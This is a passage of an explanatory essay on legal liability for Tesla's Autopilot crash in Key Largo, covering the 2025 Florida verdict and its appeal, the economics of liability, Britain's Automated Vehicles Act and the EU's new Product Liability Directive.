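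The evidence against Tesla concerned what it had let McGee do. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet drivers could switch it on anywhere, including on this unlit two-lane road with junctions. If a driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, the car locked them out of Autopilot in what Tesla calls a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He could clear one by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive. He had already done so on the day of the crash, and was one warning away from another strikeout. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

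The car also detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not warn McGee about them or brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed a visual alert, but McGee was looking at the floor. Tesla argued that its emergency braking was designed only for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and that no other car of the time would have stopped.

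Tesla's advertising made its warnings less convincing. In a 2016 commercial, Tesla claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw it, and he did not think statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had influenced his purchase. But he testified that he had expected the car to avoid a parked vehicle.

The victims' experts could not show that a different design would have saved Benavides Leon. One of them, the automation researcher Mary Cummings, thought McGee would "probably" have lost access to Autopilot that day under the stricter rules Tesla introduced in a later recall. But she conceded that he might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and that she had no data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. A survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany provides some such data, as 47 of 675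 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself.

Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to trial. She held that an injury can have several legal causes, so McGee's admitted fault did not by itself clear Tesla.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Compensation for the two families came to $129 million, and Tesla's share was $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. McGee had already settled with the victims, so he was not a defendant. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

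The jury put more blame on the machine's side than Avery's participants did, but one verdict on unusual facts does not show that real juries are generally harder on manufacturers. Tesla won both Autopilot cases that went to trial in California in 2023, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025). Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) stresses that the victims here were bystanders. Most people who die in Autopilot crashes are drivers, and in most states a driver who bore 67% of the fault would have received nothing.

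In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

Tesla's supporters filed their arguments on 9 July. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law firm, argues that Florida allows punitive damages only for conduct close to manslaughter. It says Tesla's conduct was not that serious because the company followed industry standards, kept improving its warnings and was less at fault than the driver. The Foundation relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages on similar facts. That precedent makes the punitive award the most vulnerable part of the judgment. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama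 and Georgia want the court to throw out the whole verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Foundation argues that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than the compensation.

| Possible result of the appeal | Compensation from Tesla ($m) | Punitive damages ($m) | Total ($m) |
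|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | 42.6 | 200.0 | 242.6 |
| Punitive damages limited to three times compensation | 42.6 | 127.7 | 170.3 |
| Punitive damages limited to the same amount as compensation | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.1 |
| No punitive damages | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |
| Tesla not liable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Electrek also reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the victims did not exist. Without that data, the victims would have found it much harder to prove what the car had detected.

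### The cheapest preventer

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave the standard economic argument for moving liability, which is that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. That party will then take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and pay compensation when prevention would cost more.

This argument has to account for every driver over the life of the car, including those who are tired, overconfident or bored. McGee's case alone favours Tesla, because he could easily have prevented the crash by leaving his phone on the floor. Telling all drivers to pay attention is easy too but, as the research on vigilance suggests, often doesn't work. A manufacturer can change the rules for a strikeout once, in software, for every car it has sold. It also has records showing which drivers are ignoring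 the warnings.

Suppose a longer lockout would cost a manufacturer $20 million, including lost sales to annoyed customers, and would prevent crashes that cause $40 million of harm. The change is worth making, and a manufacturer that pays for all the harm will make it. If juries always assign 67% of the fault to drivers, the manufacturer saves only $13.2 million and will not make the change. Dividing damages by fault may be fair to the two parties in court, but it can leave the manufacturer with too little reason to prevent future crashes. Punitive damages can make up the difference, but only by chance, because nobody sets them to match it.

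If the manufacturer bears the whole cost of accidents, drivers may become careless. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Steven Shavell showed that when both sides can take precautions, strict liability works best if injured people lose compensation for harm to which their own negligence contributed. Both sides then have a reason to be careful. Under this rule, the manufacturer has a defence against a claim from a careless driver, but not against one from a bystander who did nothing wrong. Drivers therefore need another reason to be careful, which fear of injury, prosecution or a claim by the manufacturer can provide to some extent.

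The party that could most easily have prevented the accident also differs from case to case. In the first 737 MAX crash it was clearly Boeing, because nobody had told the Lion Air pilots about the system they had to overcome. In Tempe, Vasquez could have put her phone away, but Uber could also have checked its own recordings and caught operators watching their phones.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

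Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024 for cars that drive themselves without supervision. To qualify, a car must be able to drive safely and legally with nobody watching the road in case they need to intervene. The government must set safety principles that aim to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

The Act splits the driver's usual responsibilities as follows:

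1. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, registers as the "authorised self-driving entity" and answers for how the car drives itself.
2. When the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors cannot charge them with offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding, running a red light or dangerous driving.
3. The user-in-charge keeps the driver's other duties. They must be licensed and fit to drive, and the car must be insured and roadworthy.
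4. If the car needs the person to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and goes on driving for a set period. The immunity ends when the person takes control or when the period runs out, whichever comes first.
5. If the person does not respond, the car must still deal with the situation safely, for example by stopping.

The handover from car to driver is the weak point. The Act requires a period long enough for the person to take over safely but does not specify how many seconds. Under international technical rules for one kind of motorway system, the driver normally gets at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop by itself. That is far longer than the average takeover in the experiments, but some drivers in a test with no emergency took more than 25 seconds. A person would legally be the driver again even if they only woke from a nap or looked up from a film in the eleventh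 second. The duty to stop safely therefore matters as much as the immunity, because it protects everyone else when the driver responds slowly.

Regulators can fine the company, order it to fix a problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result, and senior managers can be liable too. But no one at the company is automatically prosecuted in the driver's place for causing death by dangerous driving. Many fatal errors would lead to an investigation and a regulatory penalty.

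Victims can be compensated before that happens. Under a separate Act from 2018, the insurer must compensate anyone harmed by an insured car while it was driving itself, without proof that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so two companies with their own experts, rather than the victim, handle the expensive argument about software.

Most of this is not yet in force. In June 2025 the government announced that it would bring forward pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026 and that it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Until then, drivers in Britain have no immunity. Even afterwards, the immunity would not protect anyone in the position of Riad or McGee, because Level 2 cars require supervision and so do not count as self-driving.

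### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, changes the rules on compensation for harm caused by defective products of every kind, including assistance systems. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive. Three changes matter most for automated systems.

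Under the directive, software is a product whether it comes inside a car, as a download or as an online service. The main exception is free, open-source software supplied outside a business. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that come from updates or machine learning under their control, so a car can become defective after its sale. The directive does not bind Britain, whose 1987 statute still appears to have the gap for software that Lawton and colleagues criticised.

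**Companies must disclose evidence.** A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. If a rule like this had applied in Florida, Tesla would have risked losing on the question of defect by withholding the crash data.

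Claimants must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm, but some of this becomes easier to prove. The court presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

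A less noticed rule in the directive would have changed the result in Key Largo even more. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes a victim because a third party, such as a driver, also contributed to the harm. A company found 33% at fault for injuring a bystander would have to pay all the compensation, and could then try to recover the driver's share. On the Florida figures, it would owe $129 million instead of $42.57 million. European courts usually award much less for pain and suffering, however, and the directive provides no punitive damages. Few drivers could repay $86 million, so the manufacturer would bear most of the cost. This outcome is close to what Calabresi's argument recommends. As in Shavell's analysis, courts can still reduce or refuse compensation to a driver who was injured partly through their own fault.

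The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or loss of liberty. People in the position of the British subpostmasters, who lost money and in some cases went to prison, could not claim compensation under it. It also does not apply to an organisation that only uses the software, such as a hospital that gives its nurses ten seconds per patient.

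In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with claims of that kind. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The AI Act imposes duties on organisations that use AI but does not give victims a claim for compensation. Victims who want to sue a careless user of AI must therefore rely on each country's ordinary negligence law, where the individual operator is again the easiest person to blame.

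### Careless users and safer machines

Manufacturers object to having to insure everyone against reckless drivers. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups in the Tesla appeal, argues that a reasonably safe product does not become unsafe because the most reckless customers can misuse it. Florida law partly supports this argument, since it does not require makers to produce the safest possible design.

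The objection is strong when misuse is rare or hard to detect, but weak in McGee's case because his car had recorded the same misuse 23 times. Federal investigators had also recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable roads and monitor drivers better. Holding Tesla partly liable did not excuse McGee, who was assigned twice Tesla's share of the fault.

The Chamber also argues that large verdicts will keep safer technology off the market. It calls them an "innovation tax" and points out that the features the victims wanted have drawbacks. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. Uber's engineers had the same worry when they suppressed emergency braking. The Chamber adds that limiting Autopilot to certain roads was not industry custom in 2019. The victims replied that Cadillac's competing system already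 had such a limit, which shows that the restriction was feasible even if uncommon.

Strict liability alone need not slow the adoption of a safer machine. Suppose an ordinary car causes an average of $1,000 of harm to other people each year, which its owner's insurance covers, and an automated car causes $400. If the manufacturer becomes liable, it must charge $400 more a year, but the owner no longer pays $1,000 for insurance and so saves $600. This works only if manufacturers can predict what they will owe. An unexpected punitive award of $200 million, spread over 500,000 cars, would add $400 per car and use up two-thirds of a year's saving. The Chamber therefore has a much better case against unpredictable punitive damages than against full compensation. In its brief, it predicts that companies will abandon safety features but does not identify one that has done so because of this verdict.

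### Calling it assistance

If liability depends on whether a car is "self-driving", companies have a reason to say it is not. In Florida, Tesla cited industry guidance under which the driver of a Level 2 car decides when and where to use its features. A company could sell a system that does nearly all the driving, require the owner to supervise it, and leave the owner legally responsible for every error.

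The British Act deals with only part of this problem. It creates offences for marketing that is likely to make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself, which would discourage another commercial like Tesla's. But a company that honestly describes a highly capable system as assistance breaks no rule and avoids the duties of an authorised self-driving entity, while its customers keep all the responsibilities of drivers.

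Manufacturers find it harder to escape product liability by choosing a name for their system. Both Florida's consumer test and the EU directive consider how people can be expected to use a product, as well as how the instructions tell them to use it. A manufacturer that knows many owners stop watching the road after a few weeks cannot rely entirely on a manual that forbids it. Courts still have to decide how much inattention a company should plan for, and they will need the company's data on warnings, lockouts and takeovers to do so.
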